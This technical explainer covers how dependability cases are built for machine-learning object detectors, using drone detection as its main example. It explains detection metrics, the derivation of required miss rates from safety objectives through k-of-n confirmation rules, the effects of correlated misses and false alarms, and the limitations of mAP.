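# Dependability evidence for machine-learning object detectors, with drone detection as the main example

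## What does a dependability case ask of a learned object detector?

An object detector is a program that takes an image and returns boxes around the things it finds, each with a class ("drone", "bird") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. It learns what a drone looks like from examples rather than from written rules. Developers collect thousands of images, annotators draw the correct boxes on them, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its boxes match the annotators'. *Beyond Clear Skies* (Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch, 2026) reports that most developers of drone detectors use some version of YOLO ("you only look once"), a family of networks that find and label objects in a single pass.

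Any learned object detector is wrong some of the time. If an airport or an army base is going to rely on one, somebody has to say how often it is allowed to be wrong, in what ways and under which conditions, and show that it stays within those limits. A dependability case does this through a structured argument, backed by evidence, that people can justifiably rely on a system for a stated use in a stated environment.

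### One image, from camera to operator

*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (Belcaid, Bonnafous et al., 2024) describes a typical arrangement. A radar scans a 120-degree sector out to 5 km and classifies what it detects as drones, birds or other objects. Radar classifies small objects poorly, so a camera has to confirm what is there.

The camera image is 1920 by 1080 pixels, but the network takes squares of 640 by 640. Shrinking the whole image would reduce a distant drone to almost nothing. For the farthest zone the software therefore cuts the image into eight overlapping tiles and runs the network on each. The raw output is a crowd of candidate boxes, most with scores near zero, and the software discards every candidate below a chosen confidence threshold. Several of the survivors usually sit on the same drone, and a drone in the overlap between two tiles may turn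 up twice, so a further step keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others of the same class that largely coincide with it. (The usual name for this is non-maximum suppression.)

Choosing a lower threshold makes the detector report more of the drones that are present, but also more clouds and birds as drones. A score of 0.7 shouldn't be read as a 70% chance of being right unless someone has checked that detections with that score are right about seven times in ten.

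A tracker then joins boxes from successive images into the path of one object. *AirTrack* (Ghosh, Patrikar and colleagues, 2022) describes a system built to help small unmanned aircraft avoid other aircraft. Its detector also estimates how far each object has moved since the previous image. The tracker subtracts that movement from the object's current position and looks for an existing track there. If it finds one close enough, it extends that track, and otherwise it starts a new one. A second, smaller network re-examines each detection and discards false ones, so the main detector can run at a low threshold.

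At the end of the chain, an operator or an automatic rule decides whether to intercept. Operators who have learned to ignore the alerts affect the system's performance, just as the camera does.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A hit is a real target with a correct box on it. A miss is a real target without a correct box, and a false alarm is a box where there is no target. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images. One drone appears in each of 100 images, and the other 900 show only sky, buildings and birds. The detector boxes 80 of the drones correctly and puts one false "drone" box on each of 45 drone-free images.

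- Recall is the share of real targets detected: 80 of 100, or 0.80. The miss rate is the remaining 0.20.
- Precision is the share of detections that are real: 80 of 125, or 0.64.
- The false-positive rate is the share of non-targets wrongly reported: 45 of 900, or 0.05.

The last of these depends on what counts as a non-target. Here one drone-free image counts as one. But a false box could appear in thousands of places in every image, and a tester who counts each empty place as a correct rejection can bring the rate close to zero without changing the detector. Requirements also need careful wording. Belcaid and colleagues include a "non missed UAV rate of less than 20%" in theirs. They surely mean the missed rate, since the literal wording requires a detector to miss more than four drones in five.

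Testers usually judge whether a predicted box is correct by its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not overlap score 0. The tester picks a threshold, often 0.5, and any box that scores below it counts as incorrect.

The same error in pixels lowers IoU more for a small object than for a large one. Suppose a predicted box is the same size as the true box but three pixels too far right and three too low. If the boxes are 100 pixels square, they share 97 × 97 = 9,409 of the 10,591 pixels they cover together, an IoU of 0.89. If they are 10 pixels square, they share only 49 of 151 pixels, an IoU of 0.32. At a threshold of 0.5, the small drone counts as missed, and the predicted box counts as a false alarm because it matches no true box.

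AIcrowd's *Airborne Object Tracking Challenge*, a 2021 competition with Amazon Prime Air, faced this problem because its aircraft filled on average 0.01% of the image. The scoring code AIcrowd used enlarges boxes smaller than 100 pixels in area before comparing them. It accepts a match above 0.2, counts a false positive only below 0.02 and ignores anything in between. Under that rule, the same small box counts as a hit. Neither threshold is right in itself, because a three-pixel error doesn't matter to an operator who needs to know that a drone is there but might matter to someone aiming a weapon. For either use, a recall figure is incomplete without its IoU threshold.

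### What each error costs

Failing to detect a drone can be fatal. A US Army investigation determined that the drone that killed six soldiers in Kuwait early in the Iran war had evaded defence systems, according to ABC News Radio's *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian drone evaded US detection systems in deadly attack in Kuwait* reports that the Army does not plan to share technical details of how it did so. The case therefore does not show which sensor failed or whether a learned detector was involved.

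A false drone alarm can disrupt an airport as much as a true one. Copenhagen airport closed for several hours on 22 September 2025, which affected 20,000 passengers (Chatham House, *A 'Drone Wall' is needed for Europe*, 2025). Flights at Reagan National in Washington stopped for about 20 minutes after two pilots spotted a drone over the active runway (Cooper, *Flights briefly paused at DC airport as unauthorized drone appears over runway*, 2026).

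A false alarm can have worse consequences than that. In February 2026, US border officers used a laser to shoot down what they took for a drug cartel's drone. NPR (2026) reported, citing an unnamed official, that the object appears to have been a party balloon. That same week, the aviation regulator closed the airspace around El Paso for a planned ten days and reopened it within hours, though poor coordination between agencies seems to deserve much of the blame for the closure. For a detector on board an aircraft, a false alarm is itself a safety problem. AIcrowd points out that an unnecessary evasive manoeuvre takes a drone off its planned route and raises its chance of meeting something else.

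Past drone incidents are not a reliable reference for scoring a detector, because reported sightings may be false alarms. Germany's air navigation provider recorded 192 drone-related airport disturbances in 2025, up from 141 the year before (Euronews, 2025), but a disturbance is not a confirmed drone. The Moscow Times' *Majority of reported drone incidents in Europe not linked to Russia* (2025) reports that the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* found a high number of false alarms among European sightings and attributed this partly to reliance on human observers. Burrows (2026), in *Russia waged a drone campaign in Europe*, covers a later report which concluded that Russia likely did launch drones that repeatedly disrupted civil aviation. Both findings can be true, since many sightings can be false alarms while others are real drones.

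### Images and encounters

All the definitions so far apply to individual images. The people under the flight path care about encounters, where an encounter is one whole appearance of a target, from entering the watched area to leaving it. For the same system, Ghosh and colleagues report a recall of 0.46 per image and a detection rate of 0.96 per encounter. An encounter counts as detected only if the system tracks the aircraft consistently for at least three seconds before it comes within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres). The per-image figure includes many aircraft much farther away, so the two figures also differ in the distances they cover.

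Encounter performance has to be measured over whole encounters. It cannot be calculated from recall per image by treating the images as independent, because errors come in runs. A drone in front of trees in one image is still in front of trees in the next. In the *AirTrack* tests, recall per image was 0.59 for aircraft above the horizon and 0.36 for those below it, against a cluttered background. At ten images a second, three seconds is 30 images. If each image had an independent 0.46 chance of success, 30 hits in a row would happen about once in ten billion tries, yet the system managed its three seconds in 96% of encounters. If a single hit in 30 images were enough, the same assumption would put the chance of missing the target at around one in a hundred million, which is not believable either.

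False-alarm figures also depend on the unit. AIcrowd allowed entrants 0.0005 false positives per image in one contest and 0.5 false alarms per hour in the other. At ten images a second, the per-image limit comes to 18 false positives an hour, 36 times the hourly limit. The hourly count treats all the false boxes on one track as a single alarm, on the reasoning that the first box triggers the manoeuvre and the rest add little.

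Requiring a target to persist across several images removes many false alarms but delays detection. In *Below Horizon Aircraft Detection Using Deep Learning for Vision-Based Sense and Avoid*, James, Ford and Molloy (2019) needed an aircraft to be present in 31 successive images before their false alarms fell to zero, and longer windows shortened the distance at which the system first reported an aircraft. Drones may not stay in view that long. In the trials behind *Drone Detection and Tracking in Real-Time by Fusion of Different Sensing Modalities* (2022), opportunities to detect the drone lasted from a fraction of a second to 28 seconds. A persistence rule would remove the very brief false detections caused by insects close to the lens, but clouds caused some that lasted several seconds. Requiring two sensors to agree removed all the false detections in the video that the researchers reviewed,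 which is encouraging, but they reviewed only ten minutes.

### Claim, argument and evidence

The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) uses "dependability" to mean the "ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". A detector that happens never to fail is not dependable in this sense if nobody can give a reason to expect it not to fail.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), writing for the British defence laboratory Dstl, divide such a justification into claims about the system's properties, factual evidence, and arguments that connect the evidence to the claims. A hypothetical claim is that, in daylight and dry weather, the system alerts the operator to at least 95 of every 100 quadrotors before they come within 500 metres. The evidence might be logs from 200 trial flights. The argument would be that those flights are informative about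 future intruders because the trial drones resemble the ones people will fly, the trial weather covers the weather in the claim, and nobody tuned the detector on the trial footage. Even flawless logs don't support the claim if one of these conditions fails, and most of the difficulty with learned detectors is in showing that the conditions hold.

Picardi, Paterson and colleagues (2020), in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, argue that the case must show that the model satisfies defined safety requirements in a defined operating context, rather than that it performs well. A good benchmark score is not a claim of this kind. They also treat the model's case as part of a larger one that must cover how engineers integrate the model, monitor it in use and update it.

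Engineers assure conventional safety-critical software by breaking a system requirement into smaller ones, linking each to the code that implements it, and testing and reviewing the code against it. Even for this software, the National Research Council warned that testing alone is usually insufficient, because software, unlike a steel beam, can behave quite differently on two nearly identical inputs. Engineers therefore also have to analyze the program.

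With a learned detector, the chain of requirements breaks partway down. "Detect drones of half a metre or more" is a good requirement, but nobody can translate it into statements about pixels, which is largely why machine learning is needed. The example images take the place of the detailed requirements. In the NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) conclude that engineers cannot readily trace the general requirements for perception to the data that encodes the detailed ones, and that the usual measures of model performance do not readily relate to safety objectives.

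Some of the old method still applies. Belcaid and colleagues wrote their own matrix-multiplication routine, slower than the chip maker's closed library, so that a reviewer could trace the running code back to the trained model. This provides assurance that the computer runs the network its developers trained, but not that the network recognises drones. For that, the case has to rely on data and measured performance.

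### The conditions behind the claim

A detector's measured performance is meaningful only for stated conditions. The operational design domain (ODD) is the written description of the conditions in which the system is meant to work. The ODD that Belcaid and colleagues give for their drone detector includes quadrotors and birotors between 0.5 and 1 metre in size, hours from 6 am to 10 pm, and light from sunny to slightly cloudy. This description leaves a gap, because neither "sunny" nor "slightly cloudy" describes 10 pm in a European winter, and a reader has to guess whether the system is supposed to work after dark.

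An ODD sets out what may occur, and the operational profile adds how often each kind of input occurs in real use. A detector's overall recall and precision depend heavily on these frequencies. If a detector has a recall of 0.95 in clear air and 0.50 in fog, its overall recall is about 0.93 with fog 5% of the time and about 0.82 with fog 30% of the time. Precision changes even more. The detector in the earlier count had a precision of 0.64 when one image in ten showed a drone. If only one in a thousand does, the same recall and false-positive rate give a precision below 0.02.

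Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers tested a detector and the data it receives in use. Ordinary software can fail for a similar reason. The National Research Council recounts that guidance software that was dependable on the Ariane 4 rocket failed catastrophically on Ariane 5, where the assumptions about its operating environment no longer held. Engineers could at least have written those assumptions down and checked them, whereas a detector's assumptions are mostly implicit in its training images. Lenhard and colleagues surveyed the public drone-detection datasets and found that the ones with real footage largely leave out visible bad weather. Two of them report rain or snow, but their images mainly show overcast sky and snow on the ground. A detector's ODD can therefore include rain when its test set has hardly any images of falling rain, and the measured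 recall then covers only some of the conditions in the claim.

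## How is a required detection rate derived from a safety objective?

Anyone who claims that a system alerts its operator to at least 95 of every 100 quadrotors should be able to say why 95 is enough, and the detector's having achieved 95 in tests is not a reason. In civil aviation, a safety assessment of the whole system sets an upper limit on how often a harmful event may occur (the safety objective), and engineers use that limit to work out what each component has to achieve.

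There is no settled method for the last step of this derivation when the component is learned. According to *AI Safety* (2025), European guidance calls for developers to link a model's performance metrics to the safety assessment. Agogino and colleagues left open how much evidence is enough for a given level of criticality. In August 2025, the joint SAE/EUROCAE committee drafting aviation's machine-learning standard was aiming to publish it in June 2026 (SAE/EUROCAE, 2025).

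Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, uses an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft as an example and works from the safety objective to a test score. Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024) had already assessed the system in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. A forward-facing camera films the taxiway, and the system warns the crew when a neural network detects a No Entry sign. The system can also brake by itself, but the derivation covers only the warning.

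### From severity to the detector's share

Assessors first judge how serious it would be if the warning failed. Pilots themselves look for the signs, and the warning is a backup for a distracted crew. Dmitriev and colleagues therefore class the failure as "minor", meaning that it slightly reduces the safety margin or slightly increases the crew's workload. US guidance allows minor failures up to once in 1,000 flight hours.

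The severity class depends on what the detector is used for. Aviation grades the rigour of development from level E, where a failure has no safety effect, to level A, where it is catastrophic. In *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, Schumann assigns a runway sign classifier level D if it only announces signs to a pilot, C if it can also trigger an emergency stop, and A or B if there is no pilot. More severe classes also have lower permitted failure rates, so a detector that is adequate as a pilot's aid may be far from adequate on an autonomous aircraft.

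The "minor" rating also depends on the pilot usually seeing the signs that the camera misses. That is reasonable when the misses are unrelated to visibility, but low sun or heavy rain can hide the same sign from both the pilot and the camera.

Engineers then divide the permitted failure rate among the possible causes using a fault tree, a diagram with the harmful event at the top and its causes branching out below. They add the probabilities of causes that can each produce the event alone (a good approximation when the probabilities are small) and multiply the probabilities of causes that must occur together, provided those causes are independent. In this tree, the top event is a malfunction of the warning, which can result from a fault in the cockpit warning system, a fault in the braking controller, a random hardware failure, or the detector failing to recognise a sign.

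The average flight in the example lasts four hours, so 1 in 1,000 per hour is 4 in 1,000 per flight. The detector's share is a tenth of that, 4 in 10,000 per flight. An average flight passes two No Entry signs, which halves the figure to 2 in 10,000. Pai describes this result sometimes as per flight and sometimes as per taxi operation. It makes most sense as a limit per sign, which is equivalent to a limit per taxi operation because a flight has a taxi at each end and so averages one sign per taxi.

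The division among causes is a judgement. Pai keeps the budgets from the earlier assessment and notes that different ones would change the resulting numbers but not the method. The tree, however, needed correcting. The earlier version equated a missing warning with a loss of the warning function, but a fully operational system can still give no warning about a sign it has failed to recognise.

A trained neural network that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same image, so its failure probability comes from variation in the images it receives. Aviation normally gives software no failure probability, because software is similarly predictable and an error is either there or it isn't. Pai defines the network's failure probability as the total probability, in use, of all the images that it gets wrong. Like recall, this number therefore depends on the operational profile as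 well as on the detector.

### Six images out of twelve

The system does not warn the crew on the strength of one image. It looks at the last 12 and confirms a sign if the network has found it in at least 6 of them, in any order. (This is a "k-of-n" rule, with k = 6 and n = 12.)

The number 12 comes from the aircraft's stopping distance. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second (30 knots), the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft by 6 metres per second every second. It therefore travels about 46 metres before the pilot reacts and 20 metres while braking. The network must start finding the sign from 85 metres away, which leaves roughly 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the images. Twelve images in that time is about ten per second.

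With at least 6 hits needed, the system misses a sign when 7 or more of the 12 images are misses. Let p be the chance that the network misses the sign in any one image, and suppose that the images are independent, like coin tosses. The number of misses then follows the binomial distribution:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, m) × pᵐ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵐ, summed over m = 7 to 12

Here m is the number of missed images, and C(12, m) is the number of ways to choose m images from the 12. For p = 0.1, the term for exactly 7 misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.7 in 100,000. The terms for 8 to 12 misses add another 0.3 in 100,000, which makes about 5 missed signs in 100,000, a quarter of the limit. The total reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 at p = 0.124, so 0.124 is the highest allowable miss rate per image.

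A different confirmation rule would allow a different miss rate. With 5 hits needed, the formula allows p up to about 0.17, and with 7 it allows only 0.083. (The range in the paper, 0.087 to 0.177, is slightly too generous at both ends, probably because it comes from reading a graph.) Pai settles on 6 hits and p = 0.1, and writes out ten requirements, several of which state the same thing from two sides:

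- The system misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000 (Requirement 1), so it detects at least 0.9998 of them (2).
- It confirms a sign on 6 or more hits in 12 images (3) and rejects it on 7 or more misses (4).
- The network misses the sign in at most 0.1 of images (5), so it finds it in at least 0.9 (6).
- The share of misses within a set of 12 images does not exceed 0.187 (7).
- The network's generalisation error, meaning its true error rate over all the images it could meet in use, is at most 0.124 (8).
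- In test, the miss rate per image is at most 0.1 (9) and recall is at least 0.9 (10).

The gap between 0.1 in test and 0.124 in use allows for the possibility that the network may happen to perform better on the test set than it does in use. Pai uses this gap to calculate that a test needs 26,393 independent images.

It is unclear how a tester should apply Requirement 7. Its limit of 0.187 is the average number of misses plus one standard deviation, divided by 12, which allows at most 2 misses per set. A network with a miss rate of exactly one image in ten would exceed that in about one set in nine, even if its misses were independent. The limit therefore can't apply to every set unless the network has to be much better than Requirement 5 demands.

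### When misses come together

A recall of 0.9 per image is not hard to reach on a large, clearly marked sign, so it is surprising that it should give a detection rate of 0.9998 per sign. Even more surprisingly, the formula makes a much stricter safety objective look easy to meet. If the objective were a hundred times stricter, at 2 missed signs in a million, the permitted miss rate per image would only fall from 0.124 to about 0.06.

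All of this assumes that the images are independent. But the 12 images span only 1.2 seconds, and a sign that is faded or half hidden by a parked truck will look that way in nearly all of them. In the extreme case, the network detects nine out of ten signs in all 12 of their images and the tenth sign in none. Recall is still 0.9, and the network meets Requirements 9 and 10, but the system misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit.

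Real detectors will be somewhere in between. The figures below show how quickly the result deteriorates if the miss rate varies from sign to sign around an average of 0.1. They assume that this variation follows a beta distribution, which is the usual choice. A correlation of 0 means that all signs are equally hard to detect, and a correlation of 1 means that the network finds each sign either in every image or in none. Recall is 0.9 in every row.

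| Correlation between images of one sign | Signs missed per 10,000 | Compared with the limit of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | a quarter |
| 0.02 | 4.4 | about 2 times |
| 0.1 | 81 | about 40 times |
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 times |

A correlation of 0.02 is enough to break the limit, and it would be hard to notice in test data. At 0.1, the permitted miss rate per image falls from 0.124 to about 0.009, so the requirement on recall should have been 0.99 rather than 0.9. Choosing the right row requires data on whole sequences of images from many different signs.

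Driving simulations also suggest that the grouping of misses matters more than their number. In a car-following test, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that raising the detection rate above about 75% did not reduce collisions further. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect, and with short enough gaps a car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate.

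### Specifying and verifying

Pai concedes that the images are correlated and that the binomial model's conditions are not met, but says the model serves only to specify the requirements. To verify them, testers must instead check the system against all ten requirements using realistic, correlated sequences.

This works as long as testers check Requirement 1 directly, by counting missed signs. A detector whose misses bunch together will then fail, whatever its recall. The binomial calculation is still useful because developers need a target while training the network, and they can measure recall per image every day. Counting missed signs is much more expensive, because checking a limit of 2 in 10,000 takes many thousands of signs, however many images each one contributes.

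A project short of time could check recall, find 0.93, and wrongly report that it has met the safety objective "by derivation". That inference uses the binomial model for verification, which the reply rules out. The mistake is easy to make because Requirements 9 and 10 look like the last steps of a derivation that starts from the objective.

Pai also makes the stronger claim that random misses lie between the best case (always right) and the worst (always wrong), so the derived requirements are the minimum needed. This doesn't hold for recall. The network that misses every image of one sign in ten has the same recall as the network with random misses, but does far worse. A network that misses every second image has a recall of only 0.5, yet it gets 6 hits in every 12 images and confirms every sign. So a recall of 0.9 is neither enough to meet the objective nor strictly necessary, though it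 is a sensible target for a network whose misses are close to random.

### The earlier calculation

Dmitriev and colleagues had used the Poisson distribution for the same step and arrived at a confirmation threshold of 5 hits and a permitted miss rate of 0.19 per image. Pai, who reports these figures, considers the justification weak and adds that Dmitriev and colleagues acknowledged the binomial distribution as more precise.

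If detecting a sign takes 5 hits in 12 images, the binomial formula gives 4 missed signs in 10,000 for a miss rate of 0.19 per image, twice the limit. The result happens to equal the detector's budget per flight before that budget is halved for two signs.

The Poisson distribution describes counts with no fixed maximum, and it approximates the binomial well when there are many trials, each with a small chance of success. Twelve images are too few for a good approximation. For an average of 1.2 misses, the Poisson gives a 2.5 in 10,000 chance of 7 or more, five times the binomial figure. Using it directly on the misses would therefore have made the requirement stricter, so something else in how the calculation was set up must explain the looser figure. Two careful derivations for the same system permit miss rates of 0.124 and 0.19, even though both assume independence.

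### Road and rail

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) works upwards from measured misses to crashes for a car approaching a stopped car. The detector uses ten laser scans per second. The tracker drops a car after 9 consecutive missed scans, and physics and simulation show that 5 more missed scans without braking can cause a crash. A crash therefore takes at least 14 misses in an approach of at most 55 scans. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses both the 9 and the 5 for a camera-based detector.

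The rest of the calculation is again binomial, but Salay and colleagues do it separately for ordinary and crowded scenes. They measured miss rates of 0.052 for ordinary scenes and 0.045 for crowded ones, and raised these to 0.067 and 0.110 to allow for sampling error. The increase is large for crowded scenes because the test data included only 67 of them, and this small sample accounts for nearly nine tenths of the final crash estimate.

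That estimate is 2.2 in 10 million per scan, which at ten scans a second comes to about one crash in 125 hours of driving. It is a deliberately pessimistic upper bound that assumes a stopped car at every intersection and a crash after any 14 misses. It therefore does not show that the car is dangerous, but it is also far from showing that the car is safe.

Salay and colleagues also explain when misses are not independent. Treating them as independent from scan to scan may be reasonable if rain causes them, but a detector that misses a car because of its unusual shape or poorly reflecting surface will probably keep missing it. They propose a different formula for such cars. A similar approach seems the most promising fix for the sign detector. It would identify the kinds of sign that the detector misses repeatedly, limit how often they may occur, and keep the binomial formula for the rest.

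In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) use hours between collisions rather than individual images. They aim for at least a million hours, whereas human drivers have a severe accident every 100,000 hours. A perception error only causes a collision in a dangerous situation, so they multiply the error rate by the probability of being in such a situation. For following another vehicle on German highways, the target requires an error rate below 1 in 100,000. The multiplication assumes that errors and dangerous situations are independent, which is doubtful when heavy spray makes both more likely.

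Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, try to include persistence directly. For a system that keeps a car in its lane and may fail at most once in 100 million hours, they derive a required recall above 0.910 and precision above 0.995. They assume that errors grow by a factor of 1.05 from frame to frame over 143 frames, and conclude that at most 0.027 of frames may be wrong. That figure follows if each further error in a run is 5% more likely than the last, but the probability of the next error then exceeds 1 after about 75 frames, so the formula cannot be right as it stands. They then relax the required accuracy from 0.973 to 0.889 as a "practical lower bound", citing other safeguards and test results. The safeguards may justify this, but the paper contains no calculation of how much they contribute, so the relaxed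 requirement is not derived from the safety objective.

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) multiply miss rates across detectors, instead of across images as in the sign example. Their driverless freight train may overlook an obstacle at most once in 10 million hours. They judge that no current image-based detector has a miss rate below 2%, so they pair a neural network with conventional image processing and report an obstacle if either one detects it. If each method misses 4% of obstacles and all misses are independent, a pair misses 0.16%, and three pairs together miss about 4 obstacles in a billion. With two obstacles a day, the train would overlook about 3 obstacles in 10 billion hours, which is some 300 times better than required.

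Six detectors viewing the same track in the same light could fail together for many reasons. With two obstacles a day, the limit allows all six to miss about one obstacle in 830,000. If one obstacle in 1,000 were of a kind that none of them recognises, the rate of joint misses would be roughly 800 times the limit. To address this problem, Gleirscher and colleagues rely on the cameras to recognise fog and snow so that the train can stop. They also propose a statistical test of whether the two detectors in a pair base their decisions on different pixels. Using different pixels is some evidence that the detectors fail differently, but it can hardly establish independence to one part in a million. In addition, the European railway standard in question accepts redundancy arguments only for random hardware faults.

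### False alarms

The largest omission in the sign example is false alarms. Pai assumes that the scene contains nothing that could be mistaken for a No Entry sign, and considers only taxi operations in which a real one is present. He acknowledges that this makes the requirements "more optimistic than they should be".

Accounting for false warnings would change the derivation in two places. First, the fault tree treats both false and missing warnings as detector malfunctions, with a combined budget of 2 in 10,000, but the derivation allocates all of it to misses. Second, the confirmation rule would change. If only misses count, the best rule is to confirm a sign on a single hit in 12 images, because the network could then miss the sign in almost half of all images and still meet the limit. Nobody would install such a system, because it would warn the crew about other red discs on the airfield.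 Requirement 4 rules it out by fixing the threshold at 6 hits, but only a limit on false warnings could justify choosing 6 over 1, and the paper doesn't set one.

The other derivations differ in how they treat false alarms. The railway calculation counts only missed obstacles, although its voting rule stops the train whenever the three pairs disagree. Oboril and colleagues give false alarms their own term in the formula but leave them out of their highway study, where a false alarm does serious harm only if it causes hard braking for more than a second with another car close behind. Shahbeigi and colleagues set a requirement on precision.

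Pai also leaves robustness (how the network performs on disturbed or abnormal images) for later work and assumes a working, well-calibrated camera. A complete fault tree would need to reserve part of the failure budget for camera faults such as a dirty lens.

### An illustration: a drone near a runway

The same steps would work for a drone incursion at an airport. The figures here are invented, and serve only to illustrate the method.

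Suppose the airport's safety assessment is based on 20 expected incursions a year and allows one without an alert every ten years, or 1 in 200. Half of this allowance is reserved for camera outages, network failures and operators who do not react, so the detector may miss at most 1 in 400 incursions, a probability of 0.0025.

The drone flies at 20 metres per second and is visible to the camera from 1,000 metres. If the system takes one image per second and uses the 6-of-12 rule, it decides by the time the drone is 760 metres away, which leaves the tower 38 seconds to stop traffic. If detection results are independent from image to image, the binomial formula gives a maximum miss rate of about 0.185 per image, so the developers would aim for a recall of at least 0.82.

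Each step is weaker here than for the No Entry sign. The number of incursions is a guess because sighting reports are unreliable, whereas an airport can count its signs. If there are 200 incursions a year instead of 20, the allowed miss rate per encounter is ten times lower. Spacing the images a second apart reduces correlation a little, but a drone that approaches low in front of trees may stay there for all 12 seconds. If one drone in 20 does this and the detector never detects it, the system misses 5% of incursions, which is 20 times its limit, even though recall per image can still be well above 0.82. A pilot who wants to avoid detection can make that approach every time.

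The airport also has no equivalent of the train's emergency brake. When the train's detectors disagree, it stops, which causes a delay. When a camera detects something that may be a drone or a gull, the tower must either halt departures or let an aircraft continue towards it. The assessment would therefore need a second limit, on false alerts, before anyone could say whether 6 of 12 is a better rule than 3 of 12.

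## Which metrics measure what matters for safety?

An airport that wants a drone detector needs limits on both missed incursions and false alerts. Published tests of object detectors usually lead with mean average precision (mAP), a score between 0 and 1. Developers like mAP because it ranks detectors by a single number, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a particular detector is good enough to install.

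### From a ranked list to one number

Suppose a test set contains five drones and a detector returns seven boxes. A tester sorts the boxes from highest to lowest confidence score and uses each box's IoU to judge it correct or false. Each row below gives the precision and recall the detector would have if it reported only that row's box and the boxes above it.

| Confidence score | Box | Precision | Recall |
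|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | correct | 1.00 | 0.2 |
| 0.90 | correct | 1.00 | 0.4 |
| 0.80 | false | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| 0.70 | correct | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 0.60 | false | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| 0.40 | false | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| 0.30 | correct | 0.57 | 0.8 |

The detector never finds the fifth drone. Going down the table is the same as lowering the confidence threshold, which raises recall and, on the whole, lowers precision. A graph of precision against recall is a precision-recall curve, and average precision (AP) is roughly the area under it. If Pₙ and Rₙ are the precision and recall at row n, then:

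AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

Recall rises by 0.2 at each correct box and stays the same at each false one, so AP = 0.2 × (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.57) = 0.66. Details of the AP calculation vary between benchmarks. An older convention averages the best precision available at or above each of 11 evenly spaced recall values, which gives 0.69 for the same seven boxes.

The "mean" in mAP is a mean over classes. If a detector has an AP of 0.66 for drones and 0.90 for birds, its mAP is 0.78, and its developers can raise that figure by improving bird detection without finding any more drones. Some benchmarks also average over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. This average is usually written mAP@0.5–0.95, and the value at a single threshold of 0.5 is written mAP@0.5. For a detector that detects only drones, mAP@0.5 is the AP for drones at that threshold.

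### What the average leaves out

AP summarizes performance across all confidence thresholds, but an installed detector uses only one. Halving all the scores in the table would leave the AP at 0.66, because the boxes would stay in the same order. But at a threshold of 0.5, the detector finds three of the five drones with the original scores and none with the halved scores.

The detector with the higher AP can also be the worse choice. A second detector that returned only three boxes, all correct, would have an AP of 0.60 and rank below the first. But if the airport tolerated no false boxes on this test set, the second detector would find three drones and the first only two. Bloomfield and colleagues note more generally that claims in a dependability case concern a detector at a particular threshold, so precision and recall at that threshold are more relevant than AP.

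Real detectors can also improve in mAP without making fewer errors. Lenhard and colleagues trained seven YOLO models with and without synthetic images of bad weather and different seasons. On one set of real long-range footage, the synthetic images raised mAP@0.5 by 12.7 percentage points on average, but the average miss rate fell only from 0.473 to 0.469. For one model, mAP@0.5 rose from 0.446 to 0.569 even though its miss rate rose from 0.469 to 0.477 and the share of its detections that were false rose from 0.012 to 0.023. Lenhard and colleagues attribute the higher mAP mainly to better-placed boxes and better confidence scores.

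On a winter recording, another of their detectors showed the opposite pattern. Its mAP@0.5 fell from 0.749 to 0.675 because its boxes fitted small drones less tightly. But the share of false detections dropped from 0.054 to 0.006 and the miss rate hardly changed, so an operator would prefer the version with the lower mAP.

A single figure also doesn't show which drones the detector misses. On a second long-range dataset, the same detector missed 49% of drones overall. It missed only 3% of the large ones but nearly three quarters of those covering less than 16 by 16 pixels, and more than half the drones in that dataset are that small. A drone usually looks tiny because it is far away, which is when an alert is most useful. Cutting the images into tiles lowered the miss rate for these drones from 73.5% to 43.4%, but raised the share of false detections from 23.5% to 42.6%. *What Limits Thermal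 Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) also reports miss rates by target size alongside mAP, which seems like good practice. False detections can't be broken down by target size because there is no real target to measure.

AP also scores boxes without regard to which encounter they belong to. In the *AirTrack* tests, adding the second network lowered recall per image from 0.478 to 0.463 but raised the share of encounters detected from 0.954 to 0.964, perhaps because fewer false boxes confused the tracker. The difference is small, but a developer who looked only at recall would have left the second network out. *TransVisDrone* (2022) reports state-of-the-art accuracy on three datasets for a detector that one drone uses to see another. In only 82 of 175 close encounters did it detect the target continuously for three seconds. (It has no tracker to bridge the gaps, which makes this a severe test.)

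Tracking benchmarks can show whether misses are clustered. They count an object as "mostly lost" if the system follows it for less than 20% of its time in view. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a tracker that missed 24% of pedestrians per image and left 22% mostly lost over whole sequences. If the misses had been random, almost nobody would have been mostly lost, so the system seems to have kept missing the same people.

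### Overlap on very small targets

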